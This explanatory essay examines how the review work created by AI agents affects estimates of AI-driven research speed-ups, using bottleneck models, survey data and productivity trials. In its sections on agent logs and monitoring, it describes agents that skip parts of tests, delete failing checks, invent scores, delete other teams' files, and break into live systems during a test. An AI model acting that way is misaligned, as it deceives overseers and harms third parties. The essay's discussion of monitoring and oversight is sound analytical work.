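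In principle, statisticians can fill the gap by estimating the price at which nobody would have bought the new good in the previous period. The IMF considers this impractical for routine use. The equivalent for research is the number of hours an extra experiment would have had to take for a researcher to decide against it, which would be at least as hard to estimate. For review work, comparing total human hours is enough if the project produces the same result. If new tasks change the result, its value must be measured too.

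### Bottlenecks

Amdahl's law gives the exact limit that the remaining human work places on the speed-up. If some part of the work used to take a share *p* of the time, and AI does that part *β* times faster while everything else stays the same, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p* ÷ *β*).

Coding and running used to take 70% of the time in the invented project and now go seven times faster, which alone makes the whole project 2.5 times faster. The hours saved on analysis raise this to 2.9 times, before counting any new work. If AI did the coding and running in no human time, it would save only another 10 hours, the same number the log reader saves.

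Cunningham treats Amdahl's law as the lower end of a range. The law holds when a project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, so that it requires the same amount of planning however quickly code can be written. At the upper end, people can drop the slow tasks and do only the fast one, and the overall speed-up is *β*.

He also shows that the estimated gain depends heavily on when somebody measures the time share. Suppose AI makes a task five times faster and the task takes 10% of working time. If the 10% is the share before AI, Amdahl's law gives a gain of 8.7%. If it is the share now, the task used to take five times as long, and the gain is 40%. When people can easily replace one kind of task with another, the results can reverse, so that the earlier share gives 40% and the present one 8.7%. A report that AI is "five times faster on 10% of the work" is therefore of little use without the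 date of the 10% and an explanation of how people changed their work in response.

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research with bottlenecks. He argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. An ordinary average lets excellent work on one task make up for poor work on another, but the weakest tasks matter most in a harmonic average, the rule behind Amdahl's law.

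In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) gave the example of a cancer project in which AI becomes infinitely productive at half the tasks while productivity on the other half stays at 1. The harmonic average of 1 and infinity is 2, so the project goes only twice as fast.

The full model allows larger gains because a research team can move its budget to the tasks that still need people. Jones assumes that machines already account for a third of research spending. If AI then became infinitely good at everything machines do, the pace of progress would be at most

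1 ÷ (⅔ × *h*)²

times as fast, where *h* is the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do. The square appears because halving the remaining tasks has two benefits: half as many tasks hold up the work, and the team can spend twice as much on each. Automating 25% of the human tasks gives at most 4 times the pace of progress, and automating 90% gives at most 225 times. To reach ten times the pace, AI has to take over about half of the human tasks, no matter how capable it is at them.

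The choice of a harmonic average rests partly on a study by Ahmadpoor and Jones, who estimated how strong bottlenecks are in each of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They studied how the contributions of people in a team combine, and those of machines might combine differently. Jones also expects much larger gains in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design, than in fields that depend on experiments. AI research involves a lot of software, but it also needs experiments that use scarce computing power.

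Jones's formula takes the set of tasks as given, though he notes that new tools may create new tasks for people. For example, computers transformed important parts of particle physics, but people's share of the research tasks stayed high. He also expects new tasks to appear for checking work wherever mistakes have serious consequences. In the talk, he pointed out that an AI that gets 98% on a test may still ruin a project with the other 2%. He therefore thinks AI's ability to check its own work could be critical.

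Such work can change the result a lot. Suppose AI has taken over 90% of the human tasks, but checking what it does doubles the amount of work left for people, so that *h* is 0.2 instead of 0.1. The maximum acceleration falls from 225 times to 56, which is still huge but a quarter of the figure calculated from the original list.

### Extending the share to 100%

Epoch AI hopes that an improved list will give forecasters a share they can extend into the future. Suppose that the automated share of the 100-hour project, measured on the original list, was 40% last year and is 70% now. Extending that trend in a straight line gives 100% next year. Suppose the forecast comes true, and AI does all five original tasks without taking up any human time. The new tasks take 25 hours even with the log reader, so the project goes four times as fast as before AI. A forecaster who took 100% to mean that research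 no longer had to wait for people would have expected a much larger speedup.

With current weights, she would make the opposite mistake. Log reading would be the only AI-led task that still took any human time, so the share would be 5 hours out of 25, or 20%. It would have fallen from 25% even though AI took over the last of the original research that year. Someone who looked only at this figure might conclude that automation had stalled.

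A steady rise in the share of tasks automated also doesn't imply a steady rise in progress. In Jones's model, going from 25% to 50% of human tasks automated raises the maximum pace of progress from 4 times to 9 times, while going from 90% to 95% raises it from 225 times to 900 times. Leaving a few tasks off the list may therefore hardly affect the forecast early in the trend but can change it greatly near the end. Epoch AI adds that forecasters would need to know which tasks AI must take over before an intelligence explosion could begin.

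That point might come before the share reaches 100%. If AI systems find better ways to share results than writing memos, nobody will have a reason to automate memo writing. It could stay on the list as a task AI doesn't do long after people have stopped working on the project.

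## What new work have AI agents created for researchers?

In the hypothetical 100-hour project, agents created 35 hours of review work, from writing the agents' instructions to redoing what they got wrong. Engineers and researchers at AI companies say they do much of this work, and many now direct several agents at once. They also take on projects that nobody would have started without AI.

### Writing instructions and steering agents

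To hand a task to an agent, a researcher has to write down things she would normally keep in her head. Suppose she wants an agent to test whether adding mathematics problems to a model's training data improves its reasoning. She has to choose the version of the data, the tests and how much computing power the agent may use, and define what counts as an improvement. She may also need to mention that one folder belongs to another team, or that one of the tests contains a known mistake.

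Delegating work to an AI agent takes time, so small tasks may not be worth delegating. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports on a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, and interviews with 53 of them, conducted in August 2025. One interviewee usually didn't bother with Claude for tasks of less than ten minutes. Another complained of a "cold start problem". Engineers know a lot about their team's code that Claude doesn't, and explaining it can be more trouble than doing the task themselves.

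Once the agent starts, someone may have to answer its questions, correct a misunderstanding or stop it from pursuing a dead end. Anthropic's records of Claude Code, its coding agent, suggest that sessions began to need less of this help. Between February and August 2025, the average number of messages from a person fell from 6.2 to 4.1 per session, while Claude's longest run of actions without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2. But longer tasks still need steering. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

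People who steer each session less may still do as much steering overall, because they can run more sessions. At OpenAI, a growing number of researchers run four or more agents at the same time. One Anthropic researcher ran many copies of Claude at once, each trying a different approach to the same problem. A person who works like this has to remember what she asked each agent to do, notice which ones are stuck, and keep two of them from changing the same file. When their results disagree, she has to decide which to pursue.

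People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study of Claude Code users in general, new users approve each step individually, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users therefore interrupt about 9% of steps, compared with 5% for new users. An evaluator who counted only interruptions would conclude that beginners supervise less, even though they look at every step.

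Some people have also begun to delegate the work of directing agents. When Anthropic sorted Claude Code sessions by main purpose, one of its nine categories was orchestrating other agents or automated pipelines.

### What a reader looks for in an agent log

A log normally starts with the person's request and ends with the agent's report on what it did. The rest contains the agent's notes on what to try next, the commands it ran, the changes it made to files and the output that came back. If the agent started other agents, they have their own logs.

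The report on the test of the mathematics problems might give only two scores on a reasoning test, 71% for the model trained with the extra problems and 68% for the model trained without them. The log behind those scores could run to hundreds of pages. To decide whether to believe the report, the researcher traces each number back to the commands that produced it.

She may find an ordinary error, such as the agent having trained one model for longer than the other, which makes the comparison unfair. The report wouldn't mention this unless the agent had noticed it, but the commands that launched the two runs would show it.

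She also checks whether the agent took shortcuts. If the full test has 2,000 questions and takes hours, the agent may have run only 200 of them. Two equally good models could easily differ by three points through luck on 200 questions, but rarely would on 2,000. The agent might also have deleted a check that kept failing so that the program would finish.

An agent may report a result without having run the test. If its report gives a score of 83%, the agent's log should contain a command that ran the test and output that includes that number. If neither is there, the agent may have invented the score or copied it from an earlier project, and the researcher has to find out which.

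Some problems don't affect the result. An agent may produce a good comparison, for example, but delete another team's files to free up disk space. Actions outside the task can be far more serious. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their cybersecurity skills broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (박, 2026), an article on a Korean programmers' forum, notes that OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR each published an investigation. Working out afterwards what a large group of agents did is another job that didn't exist before agents.

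This reading is slow, partly because a log records trivial and decisive steps in the same detail. An agent may take forty actions to find a missing file and one to choose how many questions to run.

### Why people read only some of the logs

An agent's log grows for as long as the agent works, and each additional agent adds another log. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one agent, regardless of what it achieves, so this averaged about 25 hours of agent activity per researcher each workday.

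Suppose it takes ten minutes to read the log of one hour's activity. That rate is invented, but it is probably generous for a careful reader. Reading everything would then take just over four hours, or half of her working day. In general,

share of the workday spent reading = *A* × *r*,

where *A* is the number of agent-workdays per human workday and *r* is the reading time for each hour an agent runs. With *A* at 3.1 and *r* at one sixth, the share is 52%. If the number of agents doubled, reading would take up the whole day and a little more. She can't add hours to the day, so as *A* rises she has to bring *r* down, which usually means leaving most of the text unread.

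One way to do that is to read a random sample of the logs. If a fault occurs in a fraction *f* of all logs, the chance of finding at least one case among *n* randomly chosen logs is

chance of finding it = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If a fault appears in 1% of logs, a researcher who reads a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of finding it, and one who reads 300 has a 95% chance. The sample also shows roughly how common the fault is, which helps a team decide whether to rewrite its instructions to the agents. But sampling works badly for rare faults. If only one log in 50,000 contains the fault, the researcher would need to read about 150,000 logs to have the same 95% chance.

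Alternatively, she can search for specific things, such as every log in which an agent deleted a file or every report with a score that doesn't appear in any output. A search covers all the logs but finds only what she thought to look for. Reading a sample can give her new things to search for. For example, if she finds one agent that quietly skipped most of a test, she can look for others that did the same.

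She can also choose which logs to read based on what depends on them. The logs behind a surprising result that might change the company's next big training run deserve a full reading, but those for a script that somebody will use once and throw away may not need to be read at all.

### Software that reads the logs

AI companies now use software, including AI, for much of this reading. Anthropic published figures on its own system in the September 2026 report that also gave the 26% figure for AI-led work. The company measures the share of its agents' actions that pass through a monitor (coverage), how long a review takes (review latency), and how often a case goes on to further review (escalation rate).

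According to 박's summary of the report, in August 2026 coverage was 100%, the system blocked one in 50,000 actions, and people carried out about 50 reviews a week. Around 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's most widely used internal platform alone. At that scale, software must be doing nearly all of the reviewing.

The 50 human reviews are a small amount of labour. Even if each took half a day, five full-time people could do them all. But the figures concern Anthropic's ability to oversee agents' actions on its systems and intervene in them. The 50 presumably don't include a researcher reading a log to check whether an experiment was fair, so the figures can't show how much log reading people do across the company.

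Full coverage also doesn't guarantee that the monitor will recognise a problem. To judge whether it does, 박 writes, outsiders would need the system's detection rate on known cases of misbehaviour, as well as independent testing. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk assessment teams', so that they can verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures like these. If it does, people outside the company will do some of the review work, and a count of its employees' hours won't include that work.

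Companies also use AI to read logs when they study how their staff work. For its 2025 study, Anthropic ran 200,000 Claude Code transcripts through an analysis tool that sorted them by task and rated their difficulty from 1 to 5. A person spending five minutes on each transcript would have needed more than eight years of full-time work to do this. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether other agents had succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them, and excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes.

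People still have to read some logs even when monitoring software works well. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 logs, of which 100 contain a serious fault. It catches 90 of these but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless logs, or 999. Someone then has to read 1,089 flagged logs, about a hundredth of the total, and only about one in twelve of them contains a serious fault. The ten faulty logs it missed are among the unflagged ones, so the team also needs to read some of those to estimate how many faults the monitor is missing.

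Monitoring software has taken over part of the work of reviewing agents' logs, a task that agents created only recently. People spend less of the remaining time on ordinary logs and more on deciding what the software should flag, reading difficult cases and checking that the software works.

### Checking and repairing the results

A log can show that an agent did what it reported, but the conclusion may still be wrong. To check the conclusion, a researcher might repeat an experiment with different random settings, compare the result with earlier ones, or ask whether the test measures what she cares about. If the agent wrote code that others will rely on, somebody usually reads the code too.

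More than half of the staff in Anthropic's survey said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. Staff described checking what Claude produced, especially when the work was complex or mistakes would have serious consequences. They preferred to hand over tasks whose results were much easier to check than to produce. One person estimated that by the summer of 2025 their job had shifted by 70% or more towards reviewing and revising code instead of writing it.

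When the output is poor, the person has to repair it or start again. Staff reported that, on balance, Claude saved them time on almost all types of task, but some spent significantly more time on tasks they did with it. Some of them said they had to debug and clean up Claude's code and work to understand code they hadn't written. Others said they used the extra time to test their work more thoroughly or to keep going with problems they would once have abandoned.

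Checking also requires skills that people may lose as agents take over the work. A security engineer recalled that Claude once proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort of idea a talented junior engineer might have. Only someone with experience would recognize the problem with it. Some staff worried that they would become worse at supervising Claude as they wrote less code themselves, and one sometimes worked without Claude to stay in practice. This practice is also a new task, although it looks the same as the old work.

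By mid-2026, human code review had become the limit on how fast Anthropic's engineers could work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company described this as an example of Amdahl's law, because once code was written faster, the next slowest step limited the pace.

A person who checks an agent's work may not be deciding independently. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. Such work involves choices with more than one reasonable answer, like what to measure or how to interpret ambiguous evidence. The experimenters randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts picked that option 86% of the time. If each choice had two options, analysts who ignored the agent would have matched it about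 half the time.

This doesn't show that the analysts made mistakes, since their choices could be defensible. But it complicates the idea of an AI-led task, in which a person supervises and approves. Two researchers might each spend an hour reviewing an agent's analysis, and their recorded hours would be the same even if one rethought its main choices and the other accepted them all.

### How much time does review take?

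The larger studies that touch on this question cover scientists in general, most of whom don't build AI systems. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, surveyed more than 600 scientists. The respondents said that AI saved them nearly 7 hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research. They also reported spending substantial time verifying AI output.

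The 7 hours overstate the time saved if respondents didn't subtract the time they spent checking the results. A scientist who saves 7 hours on writing and coding but spends 3 hours checking the results gains only 4, and she might reasonably report either number.

The scientists also had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu and colleagues explain that AI had made some computational work faster, but ideas still had to go through physical experiments and validation. In AI research, many experiments run entirely on computers, so researchers may be waiting for chips instead of laboratory space. In both cases, someone has to decide which ideas are worth testing, and that takes longer when there are more of them.

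In *Science at the Frontier*, OpenAI researchers Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who had joined a ChatGPT plan for researchers. The scientists came back to ask for clarification, checking or revision of an answer after about a third of requests. Within the same kind of scientific task, these follow-ups were more common when the request called for greater expertise. This fits what Anthropic's staff said about checking complex work more closely.

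The one-third figure is a share of requests and doesn't measure time spent. A follow-up might take only ten seconds to type. The count misses any checking done outside the chat, such as when a scientist spends an afternoon comparing an answer with published papers. It also includes requests for clarification, which may come from curiosity about a good answer.

The same team surveyed 251 of the scientists. About 45% said the time they spent checking or correcting answers limited AI's value to them, according to 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a Chinese news report on the study. They still estimated that they completed research tasks almost twice as fast with AI, and that coding would take nearly three times as long without it. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubted these estimates because people, especially AI enthusiasts, are poor judges of their own productivity. The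 participants had all signed up for an AI plan, so they were probably keener on AI than most colleagues.

The evidence is thinner for AI researchers. Neither of Anthropic's two main sources on the subject measures how many hours its staff spend on review. The oversight figures count actions, delays and cases. In the 2025 survey, people reported whether they spent more or less time on each type of task, but Anthropic says the answers don't show where the saved time went. People could have used it to do more engineering, review Claude's output or leave work earlier. For a project like the invented one, Anthropic's data therefore can't show whether a speed-up calculation should include closer to 5 hours of review or 50.

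### Work that nobody would have done

Agents also make it worthwhile to do work that used to be too tedious or expensive. Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude in 2025 was of this kind. Their examples included documentation and testing, interactive dashboards for looking at data, and exploratory projects that wouldn't have been worth doing by hand. Some fixed "papercuts", small annoyances such as badly organised code that people had learned to live with. These fixes made up 8.6% of Claude Code tasks in Anthropic's usage records.

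The 27% figure is rough. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked staff what share of the work done with Claude was work that "no one would have done" if Claude hadn't. Staff chose one of five ranges, starting with 0–20% and 20–40%. If Anthropic averaged the midpoints of these ranges, the true average of their estimates could be anywhere from 17% to 37%, even if everyone chose the right range.

It is also hard for people to know what they would have done without a tool they use every day. The respondents answered their employer's questions about its own product, under their own names. People with strong feelings about Claude may have been more likely to take part. Anthropic mentions both problems and advises treating the estimates with caution.

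The 27% refers only to work that involved Claude. Staff said they used Claude in about 59% of their work, so roughly 16% of all their work would not have been done without it, assuming heavy and light users had similar shares of extra work. The survey took place when Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic's agents have since become much more capable, so the share could be quite different now.

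Extra work varies a lot in value. A dashboard may be pleasant to have but change no decision, while an extra experiment might reveal an improvement that researchers would otherwise have missed. Anthropic's pre-training team, which helps train Claude, used 54.6% of its Claude Code sessions mainly to build new features, and much of this work consisted of running extra experiments. The researcher who ran many copies of Claude compared a single very capable model to a faster car, and the many copies to "a million horses" with which to test different ideas.

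Researchers also have to review the extra work agents do. If a researcher has agents run twenty extra experiments overnight and spends ten minutes reading each log, she has over three hours of reading to do in the morning.

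## Why do productivity studies miss this work?

Researchers measure AI's effect on technical work in four main ways. They run controlled trials, ask people to estimate their own gains, count what people produce, and use chat or agent logs to estimate how long the logged tasks would have taken without AI. Each method includes some review work and leaves out the rest. Most of these studies cover software developers outside AI companies, but people use the same methods to judge how much AI speeds up AI research.

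### A trial of early-2025 tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known controlled trial, which METR ran using AI tools from February to June 2025. METR paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. A typical project had more than a million lines of code.

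Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and two of Anthropic's Claude models. They reported how long they worked on each task, including any changes they made after another developer reviewed their code.

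The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The confidence interval, a range of values reasonably consistent with the data, ran from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

This result applies to early-2025 tools and to people who knew their code unusually well. The slowdown seemed larger on tasks the developers had the most experience with. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small or unfamiliar projects, or to later models.

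To find out where the time went, the team labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds and analysed 84 hours of them. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They were also idle slightly more often. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%.

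If those recordings are typical, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, including about 11 minutes (9%) of review. A study that left out the review would have found a slowdown of only about 8%. The 9% may be too low, because testing and debugging had a separate label. If a developer found a mistake in the AI's code by running the program, that time might have been labeled as testing instead of review.

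The trial also rightly counted time spent on failed attempts towards the task. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he discarded the result and did the work himself.

### Review after the task is finished

A trial like this measures the developer's time until she finishes. That includes the time she spends making changes in response to a colleague's review, but not the time the colleague spends reading her code. It also leaves out the work of anyone who later audits the agent's log, maintains the code or monitors the agents for the whole company.

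Suppose a task takes a developer two hours without AI and one hour with it. A trial that times only the developer would measure a speed-up of 2. But a colleague needs 20 minutes to review the handwritten code and 30 minutes to review the AI version. Later, one person spends 10 minutes reading the agent's log and another spends 20 minutes repairing its code. With everyone's time included, the task takes 140 minutes without AI and 120 with it, a speed-up of 1.17.

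In open-source software, some of this extra work seems to fall on the most experienced people. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) found that core developers reviewed more code as AI helped occasional contributors submit it. Each core developer also made 164 fewer commits (saved changes to the code) a year. A trial that timed only the occasional contributors would miss this loss.

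Extra maintenance work can take months to appear. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) cites a study of open-source projects in which adopting agents led to roughly 18% more code warnings and 39% more complexity. Complex code usually takes longer to understand and change, but the extra time counts towards later tasks.

Any study that adds up hours will count a skipped review as time saved. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said a heavier review burden led to fatigue, shallow or missed reviews, and problems in the code later.

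Productivity studies can also miss work that supports many tasks. One participant in METR's trial wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he lost some of his gains to repeatedly cleaning up the same small violations of his project's conventions. He could have avoided much of this by storing instructions for the AI, which he had been too lazy to write. If he had written them between tasks, the trial would have recorded the benefit but not the time he spent writing them.

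### Why the follow-up was hard to interpret

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

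By then, many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. Another didn't complete any of the tasks for which the coin flip ruled out AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective.

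Suppose a developer has five tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and a sixth that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. All six would take her 30 hours without AI and 12 with it, a speed-up of 2.5 times. If she keeps the sixth task out of a productivity trial, the trial will find no speed-up.

Agents also made it harder to time the work. Some developers did something unrelated while an agent ran, then struggled to say how long the original task had taken. In METR's analysis of its own staff's agent logs, the person with the highest estimated time savings averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between about 1 and 1.5. METR concluded that trials in which people do one task at a time may understate what AI can do for them.

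METR thinks the developers in the second trial probably gained more than its estimates suggest. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) interprets the new data as a sign that recent models "cause material acceleration", but calls this kind of trial unreliable. So trials now tend to understate how much faster people do their own tasks. They can still overstate the gain to a whole organisation, because they leave out the review work those people pass on to others.

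### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys are much cheaper than trials and can cover work that is hard to time. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The median respondent reported being 3 times as fast at their tasks with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable respondents' work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

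Part of this gap may come from Cadillac tasks, which people take on mainly because AI has made them cheap. METR gives the example of an academic who builds a website with AI that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If she spends a tenth of her week on it and AI makes no difference to the rest, she is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

times as fast. Her research may hardly benefit from the website. METR had expected many cases like this and was surprised that the gap between the answers on speed and value wasn't larger.

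Asking about value also makes it easier for respondents to include review. One question was how long it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. That month includes the hours a respondent spent checking AI output, so an accurate answer accounts for them. A respondent asked only how much faster AI makes her may think of how quickly it writes code and forget the checking. Neither question is likely to capture the time her colleagues spend reviewing her work.

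Both questions require people to imagine working without AI, which becomes harder as their jobs change. Chan and colleagues warn that staff may not report a gain from automating a task if they no longer consider it part of their job. They add that such surveys miss new tasks, such as reading AI logs.

These two omissions bias estimates of the speed-up in opposite directions. When agents take over the coding and running in the hypothetical 100-hour project, the true speed-up is 1.43. A researcher who remembers all her old tasks but forgets the review would estimate 2.9. If she also no longer thinks of coding and running experiments as her work, she will compare only analysis, planning and writing up, which have fallen from 30 hours to 25, and would estimate 1.2. If she adds her 35 hours of review to the 25 but still forgets the coding and running, her work seems to have grown from 30 hours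 to 60, and she might sincerely report that AI has made her half as fast.

People seem more likely to overestimate the gain from AI than to underestimate it. The developers in METR's first trial overestimated it by about 40 percentage points, even after weeks of working both with and without AI. Survey respondents recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when many of the trial's developers were working more slowly with it. The two groups did different work, so both findings could be right, but the comparison gives some reason to doubt the respondents' estimate.

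METR tried to check the largest claims. Seven respondents reported a gain of at least 10 times on two or more of the questions about value. METR could examine public work that two of them had done with AI, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

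The survey also asked what share of a month's salary respondents would give up to keep their AI tools for that month. The median answer was 29%. This is consistent with a substantial gain from AI, but METR considers it weak evidence, partly because employers receive most of the benefit when staff produce more.

Individual estimates can also differ greatly from a whole team's records. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports data from Faros AI, a software analytics company, on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 the gains to individuals had persisted, but time spent on review, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains. Review time can grow this fast without cancelling the gains. If a developer saves 6 of the 30 hours a week she spends on coding, and her review time doubles from 2 hours to 4, she still saves 4 hours overall. But a survey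 that covers only coding would miss the extra 2 hours of review.

Self-reports probably overstate the gain from AI today, especially when they are about speed. The bias could weaken or reverse as people forget what their jobs were like before AI.

### Counting what people produce

Output counts don't depend on anyone's memory. A company can count the lines of code, pull requests or experiments per person and compare them with an earlier year. But the count leaves out the hours people spent checking. A merge shows that a pull request passed whatever approval the project requires, but not whether anyone read it closely.

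Output can also grow without any gain in productivity. Becker and colleagues point out that AI may write longer code that does the same thing, and that people may split one change into several pull requests. In their trial, developers wrote 47% more code for tasks of the same predicted length when they could use AI. The difference was not statistically significant, but if it was real, they produced about 24% more code an hour while taking 19% longer to finish each task. Measuring productivity by lines of code per hour would then have made this slowdown look like a gain.

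The number of experiments is just as easy to increase. Suppose a team used to run 20 experiments a month and studied every result. With agents it runs 200, but people study only 30 of them. The team runs ten times as many experiments, but people study only 50% more. Counts of code and experiments, like those OpenAI publishes for its researchers, are therefore a poor measure of how much work people review.

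A large rise in output can still reveal something about productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tried to work out what the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic implies for everything a researcher does. His simplest model is

researcher's gain = *M*^*β*,

where *M* is the factor by which code output has grown and *β* is the share of working time that went on coding before AI. With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, which is a guess, researchers would be 2.83 times as productive.

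The formula assumes that researchers produce the same amount of everything else, such as plans and analyses. Review could break this assumption. If researchers spent a quarter of their time for that other work reading logs, and produced a quarter less of it as a result, the gain would be √(8 × 0.75), or 2.45. Kwa calculates a gain of 3.22 if AI instead made the other work 1.3 times as productive.

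Longer code could matter more. Using data from ten developers in METR's first trial, Kwa estimates that AI-assisted code is 1.83 times as long for the same function, though he calls this estimate "sketchy". If so, Anthropic's useful code output rose by a factor of only about 4.4. In a version of the model where AI helps less with important code, the gain would then be between 1.84 and 2.08. Some of the new code may also be barely useful. For example, Kwa's colleagues have used AI to redo all the statistics in a project just to check one thing.

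Kwa nevertheless prefers measuring code output to measuring how much faster people write code, because output also reflects how they divide their time. In his model, an eightfold rise in code output implies almost the same overall gain in two cases with very different coding speeds. If AI makes coding 23 times as fast, but extra code is of little use without more planning and analysis, researchers move much of their time out of coding and the overall gain is 2.75-fold. If AI makes coding only 4.8 times as fast, but code can easily replace other work, they spend 83% of their time on coding and the overall gain is 2.91-fold.

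This argument assumes that people divide their time in whatever way helps research most, but some may write more code because doing it with AI is fun. Kwa's central estimate is a gain of about 2.5, but others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

Unadjusted output counts usually overstate the gain. But they can understate it when AI improves the work without adding to its volume, for example by replacing a thousand lines of messy code with a hundred clear ones.

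### Estimating time savings from logs

The fourth method starts with records of what people asked AI to do. Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, had Claude read 100,000 conversations between users and the Claude chatbot. For each one, Claude estimated how long a competent professional would have needed without AI and how long the user had spent. The average time saving across these estimates was 80%, which Anthropic used to estimate how much current models could add to US productivity.

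Tamkin and McCrory's method includes some review time, because they told Claude to consider how long users spent reading and reviewing its output. But Claude could only guess at what users did outside the chat, and Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that they can't account for the time people spend checking its work there.

That missing time can greatly change the measured speed-up. Some users developed teaching materials in 11 minutes that Claude estimated would otherwise take 4.5 hours, a speed-up of almost 25. If a teacher then spent 40 minutes checking the materials against her syllabus, the speed-up would fall to 5.3. The time saving would fall much less, from 96% to 81%, so the effect of review can be harder to notice when results are reported as percentages.

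The estimates of time without AI are rough as well. Tamkin and McCrory tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded the actual time. Claude ranked the tasks by length almost as well as the developers' own estimates did, with a correlation of 0.44 compared with the developers' 0.50 (a perfect ranking would score 1). But Claude tended to overestimate the time, especially for short tasks, which would inflate the estimated savings.

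METR measured people's time more directly when it studied its own staff's agent logs. It divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted each window in which a person typed a message to an agent. This captures time spent giving instructions and corrections, but it can miss time spent reading. If someone reviews an agent's changes for half an hour and then types a short approval, the review might add only ten minutes to the total. Reading the code in another program may add nothing.

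When METR had a language model estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, it also told the model to count zero minutes for setting up agents, finding earlier sessions or fixing trivial mistakes that agents had introduced. An engineer working without AI wouldn't need to do any of this. The messages people typed while doing these tasks still counted as time with AI, so this overhead correctly reduced the estimated saving.

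The logs don't cover the rest of the working day. In METR's example, a researcher spends four hours coding with an agent, which makes her 4 times as fast, and another four hours in meetings, so her overall speed-up is 2.5 times. Estimates based on the logs also count the full time that tasks would have taken without AI, even if people wouldn't otherwise have done them. METR asked one employee about eight pull requests, and about three and a half were work of this kind. They accounted for roughly 47% of the estimated time without AI.

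Estimates from logs therefore tend to overstate the gain. They can understate it for someone who gains even more from AI tools the logs don't cover, though METR doubted this was true of its staff.

### Gains the studies leave out

These studies miss some of AI's benefits as well as review hours, so adding all the missing hours would not be enough to correct them. METR's trials covered tasks that developers had already planned. A researcher may never plan to test an idea if doing so by hand would take six months. If AI lets her test it, a trial like METR's would miss what could be the most valuable thing AI did for her that year. Questions about speed can also miss it, because they don't measure what the new work is worth.

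People may also use AI to do a task better. Some developers in METR's second trial said that access to AI affected the quality of their code, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote. If someone spends an extra half hour on useful tests, the trial records only that the task took longer.

Review can save time overall if it prevents mistakes that would waste more time than the review takes. Suppose one in ten experiments that researchers run by hand contains an error that later wastes 80 hours, an average of 8 hours per experiment. If they use agents and spend an extra 5 hours checking each experiment, only one in forty contains such an error, and the average falls to 2 hours. The checking then takes 5 hours per experiment and saves 6. A trial that ended with the experiment would include the checking time but not the later savings.

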